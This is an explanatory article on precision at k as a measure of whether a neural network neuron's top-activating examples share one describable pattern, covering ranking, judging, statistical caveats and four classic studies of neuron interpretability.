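# Precision at k: scoring whether a neuron's top examples share an interpretable pattern

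## Neurons, their activations and their top examples

Precision at k is a score for explanations of neurons, the small units that make up a neural network. To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large collection of texts or images through the network, pick out the inputs that produce the neuron's highest output, and look for something those inputs have in common. They write their guess as a short phrase and count how many of the top k inputs fit it. If 45 of the top 50 inputs fit, precision at 50 is 0.9. In practice, k is often between 20 and 60.

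*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows three of the top excerpts for a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta released in 2024. In one, a user asks for a Python function that computes an upper confidence bound "in rl". Another lists the settings that matter in Q-learning. The third is about an algorithm that learns to steer a vehicle. A human annotator described the neuron as responding to terms related to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, and an automated system wrote nearly the same description.

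All three excerpts fit the description "reinforcement learning", though a judge has to know that Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning method, because the Q-learning excerpt never uses the term. All three also fit "machine learning" and "technical writing about algorithms". Thirty more excerpts of the same kind wouldn't help choose between these descriptions, since anything that fits the narrow one fits the broad ones too.

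### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer of the network by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. Their function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02 from the same inputs, so its activation is zero.

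A convolutional network, for a long time the standard design for image models, slides one set of weights across a picture and computes a number at every position, so the output is a map. Some researchers reserve "neuron" for a single position on the map and call the whole map a channel, but most of the papers that Feucht and Bau discuss treat the whole map as one neuron. To rank pictures, researchers then reduce the map to one number by taking its highest value or its average.

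A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as one unit of the MLP's intermediate layer and read its output after the nonlinear function is applied. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, and each neuron produces one number per token.

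Many recent language models, including Llama, use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, passes one of them (the gate) through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The smooth function, called SiLU or Swish, is x / (1 + e^−x). It stays close to x when x is large, close to zero when x is very negative, and never drops below about −0.28. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can have a negative activation. For example, if the gate sum is 3 and the other sum is −2, the activation is about −5.7.

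### From activations to a ranked list

An excerpt of 95 tokens gives 95 activations, but ranking excerpts requires one number for each. Choi and colleagues use the maximum, so an excerpt with activations 0.1, 0, 7.2 and 0.3 gets 7.2. This suits a neuron that responds to one word in a long stretch of irrelevant text, where an average would obscure the response. However, a single token can put an excerpt on the list of top examples, so a reader needs to know which one. Choi and colleagues put double braces around the strongly activating tokens before giving the excerpts to the language model that writes the descriptions.

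The top examples are the highest-ranked inputs in a particular collection, and collections vary widely in size. Choi and colleagues combined a million chatbot conversations with a 10-billion-token sample of web text. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) used about 20 million tokens for *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons. A page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of language models, lists 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 2 million tokens in total. The top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens are much more extreme than the top 20 from 2 million, and a rare kind of text may be missing from the smaller collection altogether. Selection rules also affect the list. Gerstner and Schütze keep 16 texts per list and include each text only once, however many high activations it contains, because otherwise one repetitive document could fill much of the list.

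Researchers who study image models do the same with pictures. OpenAI studied CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, using the images that activate a neuron most, which it calls dataset examples. *LINE* (2026) shows the top four pictures for each neuron in its illustrations, taken from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, next to descriptions from rival methods.

Negative activations need their own list. A neuron in a language model adds its activation times a fixed set of numbers to the model's running state, so a strongly negative activation changes that state as much as a strongly positive one, in the opposite direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found an effect that the positive list would miss. The negative activations of one Llama neuron make the word "John" more likely both after a question about a password-cracking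 program (John the Ripper) and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

A neuron's positive and negative lists may also show different patterns. One neuron in the collection of Choi and colleagues has its most negative activations on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the American Pacific Northwest. Its most positive activations are on the "eastern sierra", beers from the east coast, and a timestamp ending in "-0500", which is winter time in New York. Choi and colleagues call it a west/east coast neuron. If they had ranked activations by size and ignored the sign, the list would have mixed the two coasts, and "places in the Pacific Northwest" would have fitted only some of the examples. They therefore describe each neuron twice, once per sign, which comes to 917,504 lists for a single model.

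Researchers read top examples first partly out of habit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes this as the standard way to characterise a unit, and Choi and colleagues justify it by saying that it has often been useful before. An experiment by Tigges and colleagues now gives a better reason, because it suggests that strong activations matter most. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, on every pass through the network, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

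That defence applies to a much wider range of activations than anyone reads, though. The top 3% of a neuron's activations over 10 billion tokens could be 300 million positions, and a list of 20 or 50 excerpts comes from the very top of that range. Choi and colleagues report that a behaviour they cared about sometimes depended on activations below the top range, which their descriptions might not cover.

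### Descriptions, judges and base rates

A description is a short text stating what a neuron responds to. Many papers call it an explanation. Descriptions of the same neuron can differ widely in breadth. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives a case where the activating excerpts name Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono. One description is the token "Rolla", which fits only one of the eight names. Another is the name of any populated place in the world, which fits all eight. The narrower description "American university towns" also fits all eight, so it would get a perfect score as well.

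The descriptions behind the two perfect scores have different base rates, meaning the share of all inputs in the collection that fit each description. Place names are common in ordinary text. If half of all excerpts contained one, about 10 of any 20 random excerpts would fit "any populated place", so 20 out of 20 would be less impressive than it looks. American university towns are much rarer, so a list made up entirely of them is harder to attribute to chance.

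A judge, who may be a person or, increasingly, a language model, must also decide whether each example fits. *DLM-Scope* (2026) includes the instructions it gives to a model in this role. The judge gets a one-sentence description and a numbered set of excerpts in random order, with no marks on the activating tokens, and must reply with the numbers of the excerpts where the neuron should activate, or with "None". The judge must also try "not to be overly specific" in reading the description. Making that instruction stricter or looser could well change the count even if the neuron stayed the same.

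*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) reverses the task. Its judge is given one activating example and five descriptions, four of which belong to other neurons, and picks the one that best explains the activation. Random guessing would be right one time in five. This test is easier, since a vague description can still be chosen if the other four are clearly about something else.

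Suppose a collection holds 10,000 excerpts, of which 100 concern reinforcement learning, a base rate of 1%. A neuron's activation passes a chosen cut-off on 50 excerpts, and 40 of those concern reinforcement learning. Precision, the share of activating excerpts that fit the description, is 40 out of 50, or 0.8. Recall, the share of fitting excerpts that activate the neuron, is 40 out of 100, or 0.4. (Some papers swap the two names.) Now rank the 50 active excerpts by activation and suppose that 19 of the top 20 fit. Precision at 20 is then 0.95, higher than the overall precision because most of the active excerpts that don't fit have weaker activations. Precision at 20 ignores the 60 reinforcement-learning excerpts that don't activate the neuron.

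### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoder latents

Some neurons, called polysemantic, have top examples of several seemingly unrelated kinds. The classic example is a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. No useful phrase covers all four kinds of text, and "Korean text" would fit only one of them.

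Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one model have a single main job, if positive and negative activations are treated separately. Some of the disagreement is about terminology, since Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. For example, the neuron that promotes "John" looks polysemantic if one considers only the topics of its examples, password crackers and Gospels.

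To deal with polysemantic neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations of the first network's 512 neurons from a larger set of new units, 4,096 in the version they studied most closely. A penalty during training keeps most of these units at zero on any given token. Each unit, or latent, computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, adds a constant and applies ReLU. A latent therefore outputs one number per token, as a neuron does, so researchers can collect its top examples, describe them and score the description in the same way. The Neuronpedia page with the 2 million tokens is for a latent, which a language model described with the single word "clamping".

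For some years many researchers preferred latents because they expected them to be easier to interpret than neurons, but interest in neurons has since partly revived. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and that this takes about as few neurons as latents.

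### Fit and shared pattern

Counting how many top examples fit a description shows whether that description fits them. Whether they share any pattern at all is a different question, though the two are easy to confuse.

Descriptions of the same neuron can differ widely in how well they predict its activations, as with neuron 8883 in layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its top excerpts include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian passage about sets of data, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. Choi and colleagues had a language model propose five descriptions and scored each by how well it predicted the neuron's activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" got 0.01, two others stayed below 0.1, and one about capital letters reached 0.28. The remaining description, which listed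 word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", got 0.86. All four excerpts fit it: the shareholder notice contains "ABLE", the bug report is marked "NOTABUG", the Italian sentence has "stabilito", and the Russian word for sets begins with the Cyrillic letters for "nab". The first description's low score was a good reason to reject that description, but it didn't show that the neuron lacked a clear pattern.

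A description's fit to a neuron's top examples is strong evidence of a shared pattern only if the description excludes most of the collection. "Text", for example, fits every top example of every language-model neuron.

When people find no pattern in a neuron's top examples, the cause may be how the list was made. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, another open language model. Because a gated neuron multiplies two sums, they made four lists, one for each combination of signs. They found no obvious pattern where both sums were positive. The strongest activation there was on "door" and the next was on the end of "volcanoes". Where both sums were negative, the top examples were mostly places where "again" would be a natural next word, such as after "once". These activations are also positive, since two negatives multiply to a positive, but they stay comparatively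 small because the gate can't go below −0.28. An ordinary list of the highest activations would have left them out.

The "again" pattern also lies in the word that comes next, which is easy to overlook. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to respond to unrelated things. Often it was detecting that "boat" was about to follow, which the analysis tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

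## How precision at k is calculated

Suppose a neuron's description is "mentions Colorado" and a judge accepts 45 of its top 50 excerpts. Precision at 50 is then 45/50, or 0.90. In general:

P@k = (1/k) × (number of the top k examples that the judge accepts)

The count of 45 is hypothetical, but Tigges and colleagues describe a real Colorado neuron, which also has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

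The measure comes from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. *Precision at n* (Craswell, 2009) defines it as the proportion of the top n documents that are relevant. When the measure is applied to a neuron, the excerpts correspond to web pages, the neuron to the search engine that ranks them, the description to the query, and the judge to the person who decides which results are relevant.

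The comparison with search engines is imperfect. A search engine ranks documents in response to a query, but a neuron's ranking exists before anyone has written a description. Whoever writes the description has usually seen the top examples and can choose the one that makes them look most relevant. Careful researchers therefore write the description from one set of examples and judge it on another.

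Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call this kind of check perhaps the most common way to evaluate a description. They divide the number of strongly activating inputs that fit the description by the total number of strongly activating inputs. They call the result recall because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron will be active, and the fraction is the share of active cases it correctly predicts. Information-retrieval researchers call the same fraction precision, since they are testing the ranking.

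### Average precision

The score is 0.90 wherever the five misfits sit in the top 50. It ignores their order, even though a neuron whose five strongest activations have nothing to do with Colorado is odder than one whose misfits are at ranks 46 to 50. Average precision, a related measure, takes the order into account. For each example that fits, it takes the precision of the list up to and including that example, then averages the results.

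Suppose three excerpts in a list of five fit the pattern. If they are at ranks 1, 2 and 3, the precision at the rank of each fitting excerpt is 1, so the average is also 1. If they are at ranks 3, 4 and 5, the precisions are 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, which average about 0.48. Precision at 5 is 0.6 in both cases. For the Colorado neuron, average precision over the top 50 would be 1.00 if the excerpts that don't fit were at the bottom and about 0.75 if they were at the top.

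These figures cover only the list. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of a 2008 Cambridge University Press textbook, gives the full definition, which averages over every relevant document in the collection and counts a document as zero if the search never returns it. Using this definition requires identifying every relevant document, which is easy enough for the word "Colorado" but much harder for a description like "reinforcement learning".

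*ExpertLens* (2025) avoids this by starting from a concept, such as "apple" the fruit or "apple" the company. It uses one set of texts that contain the concept and another set that don't, and calculates each neuron's average precision at telling them apart. Neurons above a cut-off, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, count as experts for the concept. This works when researchers have a concept in mind and labelled texts for it. They have neither for an unfamiliar neuron, and precision at k is more practical in that case because a judge only needs to read k examples.

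### From corpus to ranked list

The first step is to choose a corpus, the collection of inputs that researchers run through the network. The corpus limits which patterns they can find. Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, used 86,948 Amazon product reviews to study BERT, an older language model, and tagged its neurons with descriptions such as "Packaging", "Durability" and "Skincare". This corpus would be poorly suited to finding a neuron that responds to the Gospels.

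Mondal and colleagues also checked whether their descriptions depended on the particular reviews they used. They split the corpus in half, repeated the procedure on each half, and compared the results for ten neurons. At the best setting, 95% of the descriptions found in either half were found in both. This is good evidence that the descriptions weren't accidents of sampling. But both halves consist of Amazon reviews, so the check doesn't test how the neurons respond to other text. Shone and Dunlap say researchers moved away from neurons partly because descriptions tend to change with the dataset.

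The next step is to rank the excerpts, usually by the highest activation in each. Excerpt length affects the score because longer excerpts tend to produce more accidental matches. A 500-token excerpt has more room than a 50-token one to mention Colorado far from the token whose activation determined its rank.

Then researchers should remove near-duplicates, because copies of one document can count as many separate successes. Suppose 30 of the Colorado neuron's top 50 excerpts are copies of the same ski report, which fits the pattern, and 15 of the other 20 also fit, for a score of 0.90. If researchers keep only one copy of the ski report, 16 of the remaining 21 excerpts fit, or 0.76. The next 29 excerpts in the ranking then fill the list back to 50, and the final score depends on how many of them fit. If the repeated document had not fit the pattern, removing the copies would have raised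 the score.

### Writing and judging the description

Oikarinen and colleagues advise using separate data for writing a description and for evaluating it. Otherwise the description may fit quirks of the examples used to write it. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, follow this advice in their study of sparse autoencoder latents in a model that answers questions about pictures. They give a language model up to five of a latent's top examples, after removing duplicates, and ask for a one-sentence description. They then give the language model other examples that activate the latent, along with random ones that don't, and it marks each 1 if it fits the description or 0 if it doesn't. Naghashyar and colleagues summarise the marks with F1, which combines precision and recall, instead of precision at k, but most of the steps are the same.

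If someone writes a neuron's description from the examples ranked 1 to 20 by activation and judges it on held-out examples ranked 21 to 70, the score may fall simply because the held-out examples have weaker activations. One solution is to write the description from the odd ranks and judge it on the even ones. Another is to rank two parts of the corpus separately, then write from one and judge on the other. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* does something like the second, taking its test examples from a part of the corpus that wasn't used to write the descriptions.

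The judge then has to interpret the description. If the description is "mentions Colorado", a strict judge will reject an excerpt about Boulder that never names the state, and a neuron that responds to Colorado's cities and ski resorts will get a low score. The same judge might accept the excerpt if the description were "about Colorado".

The score also depends on whether the judge can see which token activated the neuron. *DLM-Scope* hides this from its judge, while *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives its judge excerpts with the key tokens in triple angle brackets. Suppose the judge is checking for mentions of Colorado, and the neuron activates on "Tuesday" in a weather report, two sentences before the word "Colorado". A judge will accept the excerpt unless highlighting shows that the neuron was probably responding to something else. Highlighting can also raise a score by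 exposing patterns that are easy to overlook, such as the letters "stab" in "stabilito".

Precision at k requires a judge who is free to accept any number of the excerpts, from none to all. In one of its tests, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives the judge ten excerpts and says that exactly five come from the neuron in question. A judge who follows these instructions will always choose five, so only the choice of excerpts is informative, and the test can't produce a precision at k.

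When several people judge each example, researchers have to combine their votes. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a common rule that counts an example as a match if at least half of the raters accept it. If two of three raters accept each of the 50 excerpts, this rule gives a score of 1.0, while averaging the votes gives 0.67. With two raters, the rule counts every tie as a match.

Precision at k could also give more weight to examples with stronger activations. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does this with class purity, a related measure for image models. Class purity is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. One version counts all the images equally, and the other weights each by its activation. If a neuron's top four examples have activations of 9, 6, 3 and 2, and only the first doesn't fit the pattern, its ordinary precision is 0.75. Its weighted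 precision is 11/20, or 0.55, because the first example accounts for nearly half of the total activation.

A study of many neurons then averages their scores or applies a pass mark, a minimum score for calling a neuron interpretable. A single example can decide whether a neuron passes. With k at 50, each example is worth 0.02, so if the pass mark is 0.90, the Colorado neuron passes with a score of exactly 0.90 but would fail if the judge rejected one more excerpt. With k at 5, each example is worth 0.2, so the same pass mark requires all five to fit.

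### Choosing k

In web search, k can be chosen to match the page layout. Craswell points out that a results page usually has ten links, which makes precision at 10 a natural choice, and that precision at 5 may suit users who see only five results before scrolling. Neurons have no equivalent layout, so the choice of k is mostly a compromise between how much a judge can read and how far down the ranking a researcher wants to go.

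A larger k usually brings in more varied examples. In Cammarata's account, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. The description "mentions Donald Trump" could therefore score very well at k = 20 and worse at k = 5,000 for the same neuron, even though the extra examples are closely related to Trump.

The depth of the list can also affect which method of writing descriptions looks best. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* compares two kinds of description for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the first kind, the method splits a neuron's weights into many parts. Language models describe each part, using the vocabulary tokens it most favours and the examples that activate it most, and then combine the results. The second kind is based on the whole neuron's top 20 examples and the vocabulary tokens its weights most favour.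 A language model reads an activating example and picks the description that explains it better. The two kinds nearly tied on the top 100 examples, but the descriptions built from parts had a clear advantage on ranks 100 to 500. A study that stopped at k = 50 would probably have missed this difference.

If k is large, a rarely active unit may not have enough activating images to fill its top-k list. The remaining places would go to images on which its activation is zero, in no meaningful order. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the top 16 images for each latent and excludes 10 of its 12,288 latents because fewer than 16 images activate them. The same rule at k = 50 would exclude at least as many.

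Some researchers avoid a fixed k. Mondal and colleagues use the top 1% of reviews, which is 435 for each half of their corpus. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) instead takes every image on which a neuron reaches at least 80% of its highest activation. The number of examples can then vary widely between neurons, and a single extremely high activation can leave a neuron with only one example. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, samples activating examples from across the full activation range and mixes them with twenty random excerpts. This tests the description on weak activations as well as strong ones, so the score no longer covers only the top examples.

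Fifty is a convenient round number and doesn't seem to have any special status. No well-known paper established precision at 50 as a standard test for neurons, and in this literature the number 50 often refers to something else. The 2023 study of image models with the 80% cut-off considers 50 candidate labels for a single neuron. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* uses the 50 vocabulary tokens that score highest for a set of weights. Naghashyar and colleagues use k = 50 for the number of latents that a sparse autoencoder can have active at once.

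"Precision at k" can also be used to score descriptions of a neuron rather than its top examples. Mondal and colleagues take the two descriptions that their method ranks highest for each neuron and report a precision at 2 of 75%, meaning that on average 75% of these descriptions are correct. Anyone comparing published scores needs to check what the k items are.

### How certain is 45 out of 50?

It's tempting to attach a margin of error to a fraction like this. If the 50 excerpts were a random sample from a much larger set, a good choice would be the Wilson interval. For an observed share p, a sample of n and z = 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), its two ends are:

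[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.90 and n = 50, this comes to (0.938 ± 0.092)/1.077, or about 0.79 to 0.96. For 18 out of 20, the same share from a smaller sample, the interval widens to about 0.70 to 0.97. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for the high scores common with neurons. If all 50 excerpts fit, it gives a margin of zero, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0.93 to 1.

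The list contains all of the neuron's top 50 excerpts in the corpus, not a random sample of them. Running the same corpus through the same network would produce the same list again, so there is no sampling error for a confidence interval to measure.

The interval also doesn't cover a change of corpus, which is what most people would like to know about. Web pages and medical abstracts differ systematically, and the neuron might respond to a surname or a drug in the abstracts that rarely appears on the web. No formula that uses only 45 and 50 can predict how much the score would change. The only way to find out is to run the model on the second corpus and judge its top 50 examples as well.

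A confidence interval makes sense when researchers sample from a longer list. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, for example, uses 100 of each neuron's top 1,000 texts in one of its tests. If a judge accepted 90 out of 100 texts drawn at random from such a list, the Wilson interval of 0.83 to 0.94 would be a reasonable estimate of the share the judge would accept from all 1,000, though only for that corpus.

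### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A complete count can still be wrong if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose that tests on examples with known answers show that a judge accepts 95% of true matches and also 10% of non-matches. If t is the true share of the top 50 that fit, the share the judge accepts should be about:

0.95t + 0.10(1 − t)

Setting this equal to the observed 0.90 gives t = (0.90 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.94. So about 47 of the excerpts probably mention Colorado, not 45. The judge has missed two or three real matches and accepted perhaps one excerpt that doesn't fit, or none.

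The corrected share is only an estimate, because the judge's mistakes vary by chance from one list to the next. With 47 true matches, the judge might easily accept between 43 and 47 excerpts, and the corrected share would range from 0.89 to 0.99. If the judge accepted 49 of the 50, the formula would put the true share at 1.04, which is impossible. The judge could accept that many by chance, or because it makes fewer mistakes on these excerpts than on the test examples.

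Mondal and colleagues used a language model, Flan-T5 XXL, to decide which descriptions applied to each review, and had a person check 690 of its decisions, half acceptances and half rejections. The person agreed with 76% of the acceptances, and the model had accepted 94% of the true matches in the sample, which implies that it also accepted about 20% of the non-matches. Errors at these rates matter most for neurons with low scores. An observed score of 0.90 corresponds to a true share of about 0.95, but an observed score of 0.30 corresponds to only about 0.14, because most of the accepted examples would be mistakes.

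Those rates apply to a sample that was deliberately half acceptances, and they could be quite different for another mix of examples. Ideally, a researcher would test the judge on excerpts like the ones in the top 50. Random excerpts are easier to get but probably too easy to judge. For example, a judge who never mistakes a recipe for a text about Colorado might still wrongly accept an excerpt about a ski resort in Utah, which is the kind of misfit a Colorado neuron is likely to have.

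Human judges need checking as well. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, 2026) uses crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and reports that they often label examples wrongly. Because they aren't experts, they may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that require specialist knowledge. For example, a crowd worker will rarely go wrong on "mentions Colorado" but may well reject an excerpt about Q-learning when the description is "reinforcement learning". Using a single pair of error rates for all descriptions would hide this difference.

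### The ceiling for rare patterns

A neuron can't get a high score if its pattern appears in far fewer than k excerpts. Suppose a neuron responds to a small Colorado town that only 20 excerpts in the corpus mention, and those excerpts take the first 20 places in its ranking. Even with this ideal ranking, the other 30 places in the top 50 must go to excerpts that don't mention the town, so precision at 50 can't exceed 20/50, or 0.40.

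The same thing happens with search engines. In the textbook's example, a perfect system scores only 0.4 on precision at 20 when the collection has eight relevant documents. The textbook calls precision at k the least stable of the commonly used measures and warns that it "does not average well" because the number of relevant documents strongly affects it. Averaging over neurons therefore hides whether a neuron that scores 0.40 is a perfect detector of something rare or a poor detector of something common.

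A larger corpus raises the maximum possible precision at k for a rare pattern. If a pattern occurs once in every million tokens, a corpus of 2 million tokens will have about two examples, which limits precision at 50 to about 0.04. A corpus of 10 billion tokens will have about 10,000 examples, so precision at 50 can reach 1.

Another remedy is to set k equal to the number of matching examples in the corpus, a measure that information-retrieval researchers call R-precision. For the neuron that responds to the small town, k would be 20 and the score would be 1.0. This method requires counting every match in the corpus. A text search can count mentions of a town's name in seconds, but a judge may have to read much of the corpus to count examples of a broader idea. Avoiding that work is one of the reasons to use precision at k.

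## Studies that scored top examples by hand or by model

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used what amounts to precision at 60 to find out what the neurons of two image models respond to. The models had the same design, but one was trained to name the main object in 1.3 million photographs and the other to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million pictures.

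For each neuron, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 60 pictures that activated it most, cropped to the region that caused the activation. A worker named what the pictures had in common, with no list of approved answers, marked the ones that didn't fit, and put the theme into one of six groups ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. The neuron's score was the percentage of pictures that fitted the worker's description. Before submitting, workers also had to mark three extra pictures with strongly negative scores as misfits. This caught careless workers and discouraged themes as broad as "photograph", which would also fit the extra pictures.

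About 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%, meaning that at least 46 of their 60 pictures fit the pattern. Among these neurons, those in early layers responded more often to colours and simple lines, and those in later layers to objects and scenes. The scene model had more object neurons than the model trained on objects, although its training pictures had no object labels.

The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the workers judged their descriptions on the same pictures they had used to write them, and could avoid misfits by choosing a broader word, such as "furniture" instead of "bed".

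### Checking automatic labels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, labelled neurons automatically. They used pictures with labelled regions, covering 1,197 visual concepts, and gave each neuron the concept whose regions best overlapped the places where the neuron was most active. To check the labels, they showed crowd workers 15 pictures with the most active regions highlighted and asked them to answer yes or no to whether a phrase described most of them.

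The test covered the 1,376 neurons in five layers of a scene-recognition model. Workers first judged the descriptions that people had written for the 2014 study and accepted them for 882 neurons, or 64%. Bau and colleagues counted only these neurons as interpretable. A second group of workers judged the same human descriptions and accepted 91% in the last of the five layers but only 76% in the second. Workers accepted fewer of the automatic labels, with 71% in the last layer and 37% in the first.

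The 71% looks better next to the 91% than next to a perfect score, since descriptions that one group of people had accepted didn't always satisfy another. But the 71% leaves out the neurons that failed the first check. In the last layer, 194 of 256 neurons passed it, and 71% of 194 is about 138, or 54% of the layer. In the first layer, 57 of 96 neurons passed, and 37% of 57 is about 21, or 22% of the layer.

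Because a label only had to fit "most" of the 15 pictures to get a yes, a neuron whose label fit 8 counted the same as one whose label fit all 15. Each worker gave one answer for the whole set, so precision at 15 can't be calculated from the results.

### Several patterns per neuron

Both image studies looked for one description per neuron, but in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) let their judges name as many patterns as they could find. The researchers picked 160 neurons, 10 at random from each of the 16 layers of a language model trained on Wikipedia articles. Each example was a prefix, the beginning of a sentence up to some word. "I love dogs" gives the three prefixes "I", "I love" and "I love dogs", each with its own activation.

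Graduate students in language processing read the top 25 prefixes for each neuron. They described every pattern that occurred in at least three prefixes and noted which ones it fitted. They also classified each pattern as shallow, such as ending in the word "substitutes", or semantic, such as being about television shows. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns were more common in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16.

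That 65% to 80% counts prefixes that fit any of a neuron's patterns, so it can be far higher than the precision at 25 of any single description. For example, if a neuron has four patterns and each fits a different five prefixes, together they cover 20 of the 25, or 80%, but the best single description has a precision of only 0.20.

The finding that every neuron had a pattern is also weaker than it sounds, because some patterns could occur by chance. If 6% of the words in a collection are "the", nearly one in five random lists of 25 prefixes will contain three or more that end in "the". A careful annotator would probably ignore that, but a coincidence of topic would be harder to dismiss. Mixing in lists of random prefixes would have shown how often the students found patterns by chance. Only one student read each list, so it's also unclear how much two students would have agreed.

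A table in the same paper has a "Precision@50" column, with figures that come from comparing words rather than from the students. Geva and colleagues used each neuron's output weights to find the next word it promotes most, then checked how many of its top 50 prefixes were followed by that word. For one neuron the word was "part", which came next in 92% of the prefixes, as in "owing in large part". For another it was "jail", which came next in 4%. This is a real precision at 50. For the first neuron, the description is "comes just before the word 'part'", and a prefix counts as a match if its next word is "part". These neurons aren't typical, because among the 100 neurons with the most confident predictions, only 46 had at least one match in their top 50.

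### One rule for most of the list

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, again asked whether a neuron's top examples shared a single pattern. They were testing SoLU, a change to language model design that they hoped would produce fewer polysemantic neurons. SoLU makes strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones in the same layer. For example, four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 4 and 1 get outputs of about 2, 0, 2 and 0.

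To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, some of the researchers rated neurons from SoLU models and ordinary ones without knowing which was which. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 text snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with the activating tokens shaded in red. After one or two minutes, they decided whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons of each kind at five model sizes, from 1 layer to 64, and another 60 from a control model, for a total of 660.

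In the models with up to 40 layers, the raters called about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%. With 60 neurons of each kind, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which are harder to spot in two minutes.

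The raters didn't all apply the rule in the same way. One accepted only about 20% of the neurons in the ordinary language model, while the other two accepted about 40%. They found out afterward that the stricter rater had been less willing to ignore small activations. The estimated share of interpretable neurons could therefore double depending on the rater, even though all three were colleagues with the same written instructions. Each of them accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons, so they agreed that SoLU helped.

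Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron whose top examples share one clear pattern may still respond to other things when it is less active.

### The same neuron under four sets of rules

Oikarinen and colleagues cite the two image studies as examples of the same kind of evaluation, and the two language-model studies are close relatives. In all four, people look at a neuron's top examples and decide how many of them fit some description. The rest varies:

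| Study | Neurons | k | Who supplies the description | What counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two image models, 96 to 384 per layer | 60 | The judge | More than 75% fit | About 60% of neurons |
| Bau and colleagues | One image model, 1,376 | 15 | An algorithm or earlier workers | "Most" fit | 37% to 71% of automatic labels, by layer |
| Geva and colleagues | One language model, 160 | 25 | The judge, who may name several patterns | At least 3 fit | 65% to 80% of prefixes |
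| Elhage and colleagues | Language models of five sizes, 660 | About 20 | The judge | At least 80% fit one rule | About 35% of ordinary neurons, 60% with SoLU |

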